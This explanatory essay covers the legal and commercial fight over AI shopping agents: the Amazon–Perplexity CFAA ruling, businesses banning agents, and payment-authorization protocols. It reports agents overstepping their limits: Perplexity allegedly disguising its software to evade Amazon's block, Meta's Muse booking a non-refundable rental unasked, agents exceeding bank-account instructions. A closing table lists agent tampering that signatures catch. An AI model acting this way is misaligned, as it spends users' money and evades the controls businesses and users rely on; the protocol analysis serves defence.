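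So if Ruth's password opens the gate, Amazon's objection to her choice of software looks rather like the police department's rule. But the Court expressly left open whether a gate must be technological or can also consist of contract terms. Amazon did set up a technological barrier, and it blocked the Assistant for a time until, Amazon alleges, Perplexity disguised the software to get past it. Wu replies that Amazon blocked only the software while the customer's credentials stayed valid, so the gate was never closed to the customer. That describes Ruth's position fairly, but Amazon did close a gate to Perplexity. Whether that matters depends on whether a court is judging Ruth's entry or Perplexity's.

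### What the user's computer did

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on access alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, had explained the technology in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. The brief describes Comet as having three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an Assistant that works inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers.

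Suppose Ruth asks the Assistant for the cheapest kettle with good reviews. Her browser requests a page of kettles from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to her computer. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity's model chooses the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to open the second result. Her browser then requests that page from Amazon, and the process repeats until the kettle is in the basket. Her password and cookies stay on her computer. According to the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never exchanged anything with Amazon's.

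Judge Milan Smith's opinion concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the opinion describes the Assistant, "however advanced", as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

This textual argument shows only that the Assistant, which isn't a person, didn't break the law. Someone who uses a tool to break the law is still liable, and the definition of "whoever" that the court quoted includes corporations such as Perplexity. The route the messages took protected Perplexity, because the court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers.

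The same fact let the judges distinguish Power Ventures. The court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether the access was authorized, so its holding on authorization still applies to defendants who do access a site. The judges also discussed a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Ropes & Gray notes that the Assistant is more active than that extension, since it helps decide where the browser goes next. But the Ninth Circuit thought it mattered more that BrandTotal's servers, similarly, hadn't contacted Facebook's through the extension.

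The court was also cautious because judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, then Ruth and other customers who asked it to shop from their own accounts might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, which would be an odd result.

The ruling may leave a gap, though. Suppose Ruth's agent, unprompted, exploits a flaw in the site to reach discounts meant for Amazon's staff. On the court's reading, Ruth is the one who entered, but she didn't enter that area intentionally. The agent isn't a person, and Perplexity's servers only sent instructions to her laptop, so perhaps nobody has violated the CFAA. Amazon might still recover damages under tort law, which the court explicitly left aside, but its concern about agents that do unexpected things is serious. When it asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Amazon argued that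 the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

Amazon also argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that, with little other case law, the panel's ruling might "occupy the field", according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

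### When the agent runs on its operator's machines

Many agents don't run on the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If Ruth sends an agent like this for the kettle, a machine that the operator controls logs in to her account and exchanges messages with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant in such a way as to enter Amazon's servers.

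The law firm WSGR sensibly concludes from the ruling that operators should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit, but this is a strange thing for the law to reward. Ruth gives the same instruction and gets the same kettle whether the software runs on her laptop or on the operator's servers, and the same model may choose it. Wu objects that liability for a federal crime would depend on which machine runs the software. Sites can also usually tell from the network address that an operator's request came from a data centre, while requests from Ruth's laptop come from her home connection. The ruling therefore most clearly protects the kind of agent that is harder to tell apart from the customer.

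One reason to treat the two designs differently is security. An operator that logs in from its own machines may hold passwords or login cookies for a great many customers, and one break-in could expose them all. That risk is a reason to regulate how operators store credentials, but it doesn't help a court decide whether Ruth or the operator is the one visiting Amazon.

The facts about Comet's design are now in dispute. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers were doing. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had been contacting its store directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

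Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. A claim of that kind could fit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning quite well, because an employee is a person, and if she logs in to Amazon to test the Assistant against Amazon's defences, she isn't shopping for any customer.

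Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that Amazon would have a case if its allegations were true. The Ninth Circuit based its ruling on a browser that runs locally on the user's machine. If the mobile version does more of its work on Perplexity's servers, these claims could produce the first decision on the question the Ninth Circuit left open.

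### An extension of the customer or a separate visitor

Wu describes two ways a court could treat an operator whose agent visits a site. It can treat the operator as an extension of the user and ask whether the user had permission to enter. Perplexity favoured this approach, pointing out that Apple's Safari browser can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Or the court can treat the operator as a separate visitor, like a friend Ruth sends to the shop, and ask whether it had permission too. Amazon took the second view when it asked for the injunction. It argued that even if Comet's agent reaches the store through a user's computer, the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

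Neither comparison fits very well. Perplexity's model chooses Ruth's kettle, while Safari just fills in her address. A friend would both choose the kettle and go into the shop. With Comet, the choosing happens largely at Perplexity, but Comet visits the shop's website from Ruth's laptop. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that at the oral argument in June the judges were sceptical that an agent gains authorized access through its users, and struggled with both sides' arguments. Two months later they ruled for Perplexity without deciding whether that access would have been authorized.

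Under Wu's test of whom the agent was acting for, courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has her authorization, whatever machine it runs on. The site could rebut this by pointing to a particular access that served the operator's own ends. The operator would then count as a separate visitor and need the site's permission. Wu builds on Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, who argues that opening an account for somebody gives rights to her and her agents, but the agents may use the account only to act for her. This is very close to inherited standing as a rule of computer trespass.

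A 2018 Ninth Circuit decision gives the idea some support. Rimini Street provided technical support to companies that held licences for Oracle's software. It downloaded Oracle's support files for them with automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited. Applying California's counterpart to the CFAA, the court held that taking data by a prohibited method does not violate the statute when the taking itself is generally permitted. Rimini's customers were entitled to the files, so Rimini could download them on their behalf, even with prohibited tools.

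On the facts before the Ninth Circuit, Comet's conduct is permitted under Wu's distinction. Even the district court that ruled against Perplexity found that the company transmitted data from customers' sessions to carry out tasks those customers had requested. Wu thinks the alleged disguise doesn't change this, because its purpose was to let the Assistant keep shopping for customers.

Power's promotional campaign would probably fail Wu's test. Power was acting for a user when it fetched her Facebook updates so that she could read them alongside others. But it was acting for itself when it used her account to advertise itself to her friends, and it isn't obvious that her clicking to consent made the campaign hers. Applying the test might therefore lead to the same result in Power Ventures, at least for the promotions, without letting every site block any agent it likes.

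The test is harder to apply when one visit serves two purposes. Suppose the operator keeps the screenshots from Ruth's session and trains its next shopping model on them. The purchase required the screenshots, but the training did nothing for her. The training looks like the operator's own project, yet it involved no extra visit to Amazon and took place on the operator's own servers. Wu expects sites to spot suspicious requests as they arrive and to find the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. That could work if an agent sent to buy one kettle also copied the price of every other kettle in the store. In the training case, Amazon would have to sue before it had any evidence that the training had happened.

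The exception is also hard to reconcile with Van Buren, which Wu relies on for his presumption. The Court held that the sergeant's corrupt purpose didn't make his access unauthorized, so it is unclear why an operator's purpose should matter more. Perhaps the difference is that the sergeant had been given his own login, while an operator has only the access Ruth lent it and loses permission once it stops acting for her. This seems right for a visit that the operator makes purely for itself. It is less convincing for a visit that Ruth also wanted, and many ordinary visits would be of this kind if operators earned commissions on what their agents buy.

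### Should a site have a veto?

EFF argued that when someone uses a tool to access a site, the tool's developer isn't the one accessing it. Otherwise sites could forbid password managers, or the screen readers that blind people rely on. Its brief gives examples of companies using computer crime law in roughly this way. In 2020 Facebook threatened the small developer of the Friendly Social Browser, which let people change how Facebook looked to them. Companies have also used the CFAA for decades against services that compare prices.

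EFF also made a broader argument, that most Amazon pages are public and so have no access barrier to bypass. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had said much the same of public LinkedIn profiles, in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that copied data from those profiles. But Amazon's injunction concerned the password-protected parts of its store. An agent can look up the price of a kettle without an account, but it has to log in to see Ruth's past orders or charge her stored card. Unlike the argument that developers aren't the ones accessing the site, the argument about public pages doesn't cover these acts.

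In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute argue that a service which accesses what a user may access, at her request, "stands in the user's shoes". Their main concern is research, which often relies on this kind of access. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension to share the political advertisements that Facebook showed them, and Facebook's parent company threatened the project with legal action. The brief also cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed cited a fear that X would sue. If a company could make such work a crime by having its lawyers send a letter, it could largely decide who investigates it.

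These are strong reasons to keep criminal law out of disputes over software a user has chosen, but they don't establish that a shop must serve every agent. A narrow reading of the CFAA also wouldn't remove the researchers' fear of lawsuits, since a company can still sue for breach of contract.

Amazon's case is stronger as a claim about its own property. It pays for the servers, it told Perplexity clearly what it didn't want, and its customers had agreed to its conditions. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, asks why the law shouldn't back up such clear wishes. He accepts that site owners need to be able to refuse access to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need. Amazon's own conduct gives some grounds for that suspicion. Its Buy for Me feature sends an agent to buy things from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers,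 and Wu observes that a rule letting any site block any agent would apply to this one too.

The harm from a veto depends largely on the site's market power. If a small kettle shop turns away agents, Ruth can send hers to another shop. If a very large store does so, it can make her search its listings herself while its own shopping assistant has no rival there, and an agent that compares prices everywhere else will miss much of the market. The CFAA is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases because its test of authorization is the same for both shops, and competition law is better suited to it.

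### Contract terms and technical blocks

The August ruling does not give agents a right to access websites. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The case had not gone to trial, so the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win.

hiQ's fate shows how much a site can still do after losing an appeal on the CFAA. hiQ won its argument in the Ninth Circuit in April 2022. By November the district court had found that its scraping and its use of fake profiles breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in December with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray recount. The Ninth Circuit's ruling had concerned only public profiles, and the final judgment, to which hiQ agreed, also made it liable under the CFAA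 for reaching password-protected pages through fake accounts.

Contract law lets a website act against the customer as well as the agent's operator. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use agents in ways the terms prohibit. Wu finds nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon has done this to anyone who used the Assistant, probably because shops don't like to lose customers. A contract claim is harder to bring against an operator that never agreed to the terms, so Amazon might need another claim, for example that the operator induced customers to break them.

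Amazon can also block agents, as it did with Meta's assistant, Muse, in September 2026. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a message citing conditions "to which our customers have agreed". An operator can disguise its agent to get around a block, but Amazon's engineers have identified Comet by analysing its network traffic and browser data. The August ruling does not require Amazon to let a recognized agent through. A customer who wanted to insist on access for her agent would need a statute like the draft AI AGENT Act. Until then, if Amazon blocks her agent, she can still log in and buy the kettle herself.

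## Why do some businesses exclude agents altogether?

In the autumn of 2026, several large American companies began turning away agents that their customers had sent. The Ninth Circuit had left them free to use contract terms and technical blocks to do this, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) was advising retailers to explicitly ban automated agents in their terms of use. Over the same months, some of these companies' direct competitors were letting agents in.

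### Who bars what

On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent Meta had launched early that month that can fill out forms, send emails and shop with a single-use card number. Amazon had asked Meta to keep Muse away from its store, and Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, said that applications that shop at other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and let each business decide whether to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

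JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, forbids third parties to log in with a customer's credentials. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An agent can still read some data, such as balances, through a connector like Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps, but it can't send money or pay a bill, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Citi has much the same rule.

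United Airlines' rule of 11 November is the broadest. Its website terms require automated agents to have written permission to use the site or app, and its contract of carriage, which governs every ticket, prohibits agents from making, changing or servicing bookings. Travel Noire reports that the definition of an agent includes assistants working under the traveller's supervision, and that United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice. It will honour bookings that agents made before the announcement. The rule also covers bookings through travel agencies, which may use only their own AI tools, and only with United's permission, according to Colhoun in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*.

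Delta, by contrast, lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for supervising the agent, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. American also lets agents book in some circumstances. Southwest lets ChatGPT users search its flights but requires them to pay on its own site. Walmart has partnered with Muse, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, The Indian Express reports.

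Delta and United sell nearly the same product under the same federal regulators. Delta may turn out to have been careless, but its policy is fairly good evidence that neither the law nor basic security requires an airline to bar every agent.

### Passwords

United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives as its first reason that sharing a login with an agent can expose sensitive information. This is a serious worry, because an operator with Ruth's password, or a thief who steals it from the operator, can do anything in her account. Meta says Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. That should stop the model from repeating a password in an email, but it doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has logged in. Meta employees who tested Muse found it displaying what appeared to be other users' bank balances, according to internal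 chats that Reuters obtained and Biometric Update describes. Meta called these "isolated incidents".

But the danger comes from the password, and an agent doesn't need one. A service can give the agent its own credential, which expires after a set time and allows only certain actions. The World Bank recommends this in a recent report with the International Telecommunication Union. The brokerage Charles Schwab, which blocks agents that log in as customers, is building something similar. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes a planned connection that would let agents look up balances and do research but not move money.

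So the risk supports a ban on borrowed passwords, at least once customers have another way to connect their agents. United hadn't announced any agreement that would provide one. Until it does, customers determined to use an agent have to share their passwords, the practice that worries United, and hope the company doesn't notice.

### Purchases nobody wanted

United also warns of unintended purchases, account changes and spending of miles. Michael Zureik, an adviser to the identity company Indicio, gives the hypothetical example of Sarah, a traveller whose household assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles one night. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can see only that the miles are gone. In the same internal tests, Muse actually booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission.

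There is less evidence from banks. Axios reported in October that some agents in customers' accounts seemed to go beyond their instructions, and that some had contacted the banks' call centres. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said the bank hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms.

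A business could prevent most unwanted purchases by asking the customer to confirm them. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, says the bank is working with AI companies to ensure a human authorizes any money leaving an account. An airline could do the same for tickets and miles while letting agents do everything else. The request would have to reach the customer somewhere her agent can't answer it. An agent that reads her email can also click a confirmation link, so a passkey on her phone that requires her fingerprint would be better than an emailed link.

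Delta makes the customer bear the risk. This is close to existing law, under which Ruth usually has to pay for what her software orders. But the airline still has to handle complaints, and blame may be hard to assign. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) describes a hypothetical failed booking in which the hotel blames the booking platform, the platform blames the AI company, the AI company blames an ambiguous prompt, and the traveller insists that "Paris" did not mean Paris, Texas. A company that expects many such disputes has some reason to refuse agent bookings for a while. That reason is weaker for a refundable ticket than for a wire transfer, and it doesn't apply to looking up a fare.

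### Agents that don't say what they are

SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in each request, and that Muse didn't. Amazon complained of an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", with access to purchase histories.

A shop has good reasons to want to know whether a customer or an agent is placing an order. If an account that normally buys one book a month suddenly orders six phones, it helps to know whether a thief has the password or the owner has a new agent. Many businesses currently can't tell. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, reports that banks and airlines in particular find it increasingly hard to distinguish customers from their agents.

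All of this supports barring agents that hide what they are. But Amazon had asked Meta to take Muse off Amazon's site, not just to label it, and in the second half of the statement, Amazon's spokesperson also claimed a right to refuse labelled agents. Muse's failure to identify itself doesn't justify that separate demand.

A general ban may also make agents harder to recognize. Once a site blocks labelled agents, the remaining ones look like people, and the site has to guess from behaviour which visitors are agents. Such guesses already hurt human customers. In Pizza in Motion's *United Is Shutting Down Searches For Paid Tickets On Their Own Website* (2024), a frequent passenger complained that United's site had started treating him as a bot and blocking him when he searched for flights.

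### What a search costs

Flight searches cost airlines money, and United presumably wants to avoid a surge of them from bots, according to airline analyst Henry Harteveldt in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United's statement doesn't mention this reason. Ruth might check three dates, while her agent could check every date in March, at four airports, every hour. Automated searches can also tie up seats that other travellers want, according to AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

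United has used this argument before, when it accused Expert Flyer, a service that searched for upgrades and award seats, of taking bandwidth from "regular consumers". Live and Let's Fly's *The Real Reason United Is Blocking Award and Upgrade Space* suggests that the dispute was really over payment. It also predicts that customers would phone United with the same questions, which was unlikely to save the airline money.

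A limit on searches would address the cost directly, and United could set it high enough that no human would notice. It could also charge for searches above the limit. A ban on bookings is a poor way to reduce this cost, because only searches that end in a sale pay for themselves. Accounts differ on whether the policy stops searches too. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, writes that agents can still browse United's website to compare fares, whereas the terms that Travel Noire describes require permission to access the site for any purpose. If Small is right, United still pays for agents' searches while refusing the bookings that could cover the cost.

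### The question about the bags

United argues that automated actions could violate federal aviation and transport regulations. Its only example is that check-in "requires human acknowledgment" that a passenger's bags don't contain banned substances like explosives. United doesn't cite the regulation or claim that federal authorities have prohibited agents from booking.

It makes sense for United to require passengers to confirm for themselves at check-in that they haven't packed anything forbidden. The acknowledgment is partly a statement about the suitcase and partly a warning to the passenger, who may not know that something she has packed is forbidden. If her agent ticks the box, she never sees the warning. But United can't be sure that passengers answer for themselves even now. A mother checking in a family of four on her phone may tick the box without asking her teenagers what they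 packed.

Among United's reasons, the baggage question is the clearest example of something a person should do herself, but it supports very little of the ban because it is a reason to keep agents away from only one screen. The agent could do the rest of the check-in and then hand over to Ruth. Southwest already makes a similar handover when it sends ChatGPT users to its own site to pay. The agent could also book the ticket, possibly months before Ruth packs.

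### Another middleman

The day before the announcement, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason: "To be honest, I don't want to create another middleman," according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Airlines already deal with Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said part of the worry is that AI intermediaries could eventually seek payment for bookings that customers now make directly, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026).

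United seems to have disliked intermediaries well before AI agents existed. In December 2012 it stopped TripIt, a trip-planning service, from reading customers' mileage accounts, according to Wandr.me (2012). American, Delta and Southwest had already blocked such services. TripIt only tracked miles, so it couldn't have bought anyone a ticket by mistake.

Kirby's concern is reasonable in the long run. An agent that books on United's own website as Ruth takes nothing from United. But if fifty million people come to book through one operator, that operator could threaten to send them to Delta unless United paid a commission. If United paid, it would pass some of the cost on to passengers. It could refuse and still admit agents, but its bargaining position would be much weaker than it is today. Passengers would also have reason to complain if their agent steered them for money, and a rule against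 secret commissions would help both them and United.

Amazon has more to lose from shopping agents than Walmart does. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon's real concern may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising, since targeted ads don't work if no human sees the products. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* adds that Amazon could lose its influence over what people buy if they start their shopping with an agent instead. Walmart has a reason to let agents in, because a customer whose agent can't get into Amazon may well send it to Walmart.

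Amazon also has its own agents, including Buy for Me, which shops on other retailers' sites and is the kind of application Amazon's spokesperson was describing. Amazon can run Buy for Me and block Muse without contradicting itself if Buy for Me identifies itself and stays away from any shop that objects. But this would only show that Amazon accepts every store's right to refuse agents, and that right is worth far more to a store of Amazon's size.

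Banks have a similar conflict of interest. They profit from customers who leave money in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent could move that money every night to whichever account paid most. Bank stocks came under pressure in September, after Muse topped the download charts, partly because of this fear. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan has begun testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts customers' cash flow and moves their funds to earn more. Smart Cash presumably won't move those funds to another bank, as an outside agent might.

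The safety reasons may still be sincere. Amazon can dislike losing advertising and also be right that Muse should identify itself. But a company with a commercial reason to keep agents out will probably be slow to look for a safe way to let them in, even when a narrower rule would deal with every risk it has named.

### "She can still book it herself"

The businesses' best reply is that they don't need a safety reason, because a private company may generally choose how it sells. A restaurant can refuse to work with delivery apps, and nobody thinks this wrongs the people who wanted to order that way. Ruth keeps her account, her miles and the same fares as everyone else, and she can fly Delta if she dislikes the policy.

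She may not be losing much, either. Harteveldt doesn't expect United's ban to make good fares harder to find, because Kayak and Google Flights will still list them. When AFAR's reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún, it took 21 minutes to find one for $767. Google's ordinary AI search found a fare $138 lower in under ten seconds, and Muse found the same fare in three minutes. An agent is still useful to somebody who is asleep or at work, but judging by this very small test, most people would do about as well booking for themselves.

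The comparison with delivery apps doesn't quite fit, however. A restaurant that refuses the apps is declining to open another sales channel. United already sells tickets to Ruth on its website, and her agent would use that website, at United's price, with her card. United is therefore restricting how she uses a channel that is already open to her. Its rule applies even if she watches an assistant in her browser fill in the form. A company can have good reasons for such a rule, as a museum does when it bans flash photography, but the right to choose its sales channels isn't one of them. Ruth also has a harder time going elsewhere if United has the only direct flight, or if the company is the bank that holds her mortgage.

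The reply fails most clearly for people who can't easily do it themselves. United exempts accessibility tools, and its *Web accessibility standards* describes pages with a consistent structure that people can navigate from a keyboard. That helps a blind customer who uses a screen reader, but it does less for someone with a brain injury who loses track halfway through a booking, or someone whose hands hurt after a minute of typing. They may need software that carries out an instruction like "the morning flight, on the aisle". Such software is an accessibility tool to the person who relies on it, but it also appears to be an AI agent under United's contract.

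United could read its exemption generously and let these customers through. It would then need a way to recognize them, and asking people to prove a disability before buying a ticket is intrusive. A simpler option would be to exempt any agent whose user is present and confirms the purchase, without asking why she uses it. United would then have to remove supervised assistants from its definition.

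These customers could also phone United or ask a friend. United doesn't object if a friend books for Ruth on her laptop, even though he could misread a date or see her card number, as an agent could. But United may cancel a disabled customer's ticket if she relies on software for the same help.

### Four rides

Excluding agents affects few people so far. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and Engadget reports that AI agents accounted for 500 Uber Eats orders and four rides. That is about one in 635,000. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents a week, and United has detected relatively few agent bookings.

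These numbers are probably too low, because a company can count only the agents it recognizes, and Muse was less than two months old at Halloween. They could also rise quickly. Small writes that United's ban is mostly about where air travel is headed, and eMarketer thinks Amazon is right to keep agents out for now but will eventually have to let them in.

Still, the case for a complete ban is weaker while there are so few agents. A handful of them can't add much to an airline's search costs, and they let it find out at little expense how often agents make mistakes. With so few bookings, United could have asked every customer to confirm what her agent had bought and assigned staff to check the results by hand.

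## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

Suppose an agent asks to buy a $199 pair of sneakers on Ruth's behalf. Even a shop that is willing to serve agents may want proof of four facts: which software is making the request, which operator runs it, which person it serves, and what that person approved.

Proving one fact about an agent or its user doesn't prove the others. A reputable operator's agent may be working for someone who has stolen Ruth's account. Ruth's passport shows who she is, but not that she wants sneakers. Even if her signed approval shows that she wants them, the software holding it may not be able to shop competently. An operator can also replace the AI model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name.

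Since 2025, companies have published several protocols that each prove some of these facts. They are at different stages, and a shop could use one without the others. An example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* helps explain them. An agent may spend up to $200 on a limited-edition pair of sneakers that costs $199, and its authority expires after an hour. In this version, the buyer is Ruth, who will be asleep when the sneakers go on sale.

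### Ruth approves a limit

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. At launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, it used separate records for the shopper's request, the final basket and the payment. The current version, 0.2, has two kinds of record, called mandates. A checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the shop. A payment mandate states how much the agent may spend and by what means, and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies Ruth's card details) and the shop's payment processor.

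Mandates rely on digital signatures. The signer signs each one with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

Ruth tells her agent what she wants, and the agent drafts both mandates. A separate screen then shows her the terms and asks her to confirm them, for example with her fingerprint. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, forbids using a language model to run this screen. The rule is sensible because an agent that had misunderstood Ruth could also misdescribe the mandate to her. The shop hasn't made up a basket yet, so she approves "open" mandates, which contain only limits and the agent's public key. A thief who copies these mandates can't use them without the agent's private key.

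Under AP2, Ruth can sign the mandate with her own key, or the operator can sign for her if the companies that check the mandate trust it to do so. In the documentation's example, the operator signs, so the shop has only the operator's word that Ruth approved anything. A dishonest operator, or a hacker who had stolen its key, could sign for sneakers that Ruth never approved.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google to work alongside AP2, has a stronger chain. *Legal Context Protocol* describes how the card's issuer signs a credential, valid for about a year, that ties the consumer's identity to her card. The consumer then signs the limits on what her agent may do, and the agent, last in the chain, must keep its purchase within them. This is better evidence of what Ruth approved, because she signs the limits herself and her bank confirms her identity. But the specification is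 an early draft, version 0.1, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*.

### The agent arrives at the shop

When the sneakers go on sale, Ruth's agent requests the page that lists them. Websites have traditionally recognized bots by their user-agent string and network address, and a bot can fake both. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, has proposed Web Bot Auth, which replaces these identifiers with a signature on each request.

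Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. The agent's developer registers it with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests with the private key. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature covers the site's name and the page's path. It expires after an hour and includes a single-use code so that nobody can copy the request and send it again. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

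Cloudflare checks all of this for the shop, which can turn the agent away if the signature fails. But the signature in this example doesn't cover a price, so the agent's requests would still carry a valid signature whether it later tried to pay $150 or $210.

A signed request may not show whose agent sent it. Cloudflare has a category of "signed agents" for bots that act for individual users, and Lee explains in *The age of agents* that the signature comes from the infrastructure or remote browsing platform the agent uses. Browserbase, one of the first members, supplies browsers to other companies' AI applications. Its signature shows that a request came through its platform, but not necessarily which company's agent made the request, let alone which customer the agent was acting for. A developer can partly fix this by giving its own application a distinct signature, as Cloudflare did for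 a link-scanning tool that runs on Cloudflare's browsing platform.

A signature also can't show that the software hasn't changed since last month. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, calls one version of this problem "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its level of trust and authorization stays the same (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*).

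The card networks' protocols can link the agent to a consumer, which will be enough for most sales. If the shop wants to know more about Ruth, it could use x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. According to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*, the shop asks for the particular claim it needs, such as a verified name, an age or proof of being human. The agent presents a credential that supports the claim, along with its authorization. The shop decides which issuers it accepts, and checks the claim and whether the authorization covers this action. (The similar name x402 belongs to a protocol for making payments.)

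Ruth can prove that she is over 18 this way without revealing her birthday. But an age credential doesn't limit what her agent can pay, so the shop also needs an authorization that includes the price. Proof says its platform can bind a verified identity to an AP2 mandate.

### The agent pays

Once the agent has put the sneakers in the basket, the shop signs a record listing one pair, women's size 9, $199. The agent calculates a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then writes two "closed" mandates, one for this exact basket and one for a payment of $199. It puts the hash in both and signs them with its own key.

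The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks that the payment is within Ruth's limits and returns a token, a restricted stand-in for her card number. The agent passes the token to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the fingerprint matches the basket it signed and that the basket fits what Ruth allowed, then starts the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent, and the payment receipt also goes to the credential provider.

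All of these checks must run in ordinary code, not in a language model that an agent could persuade to let it through. The table below shows what should happen if Ruth's agent misbehaves.

| What the agent does | Who should catch it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the price in the basket from $199 to $150 | The shop, because the fingerprint no longer matches | The shop rejects the order |
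| Asks to pay $210 | The credential provider, because Ruth's limit is $200 | The agent gets no token |
| Raises Ruth's limit to $300 | The credential provider, because the signature on the open mandate fails | The agent gets no token |
| Puts two pairs in the basket | The shop, because Ruth allowed one | The shop rejects the order |
| Authorizes $200 for the $199 basket | The payment processor, which must check that the payment fits the basket | The processor should refuse the payment |
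| Pays $199 when another shop sells the same pair for $150 | Nobody | The sale goes through |

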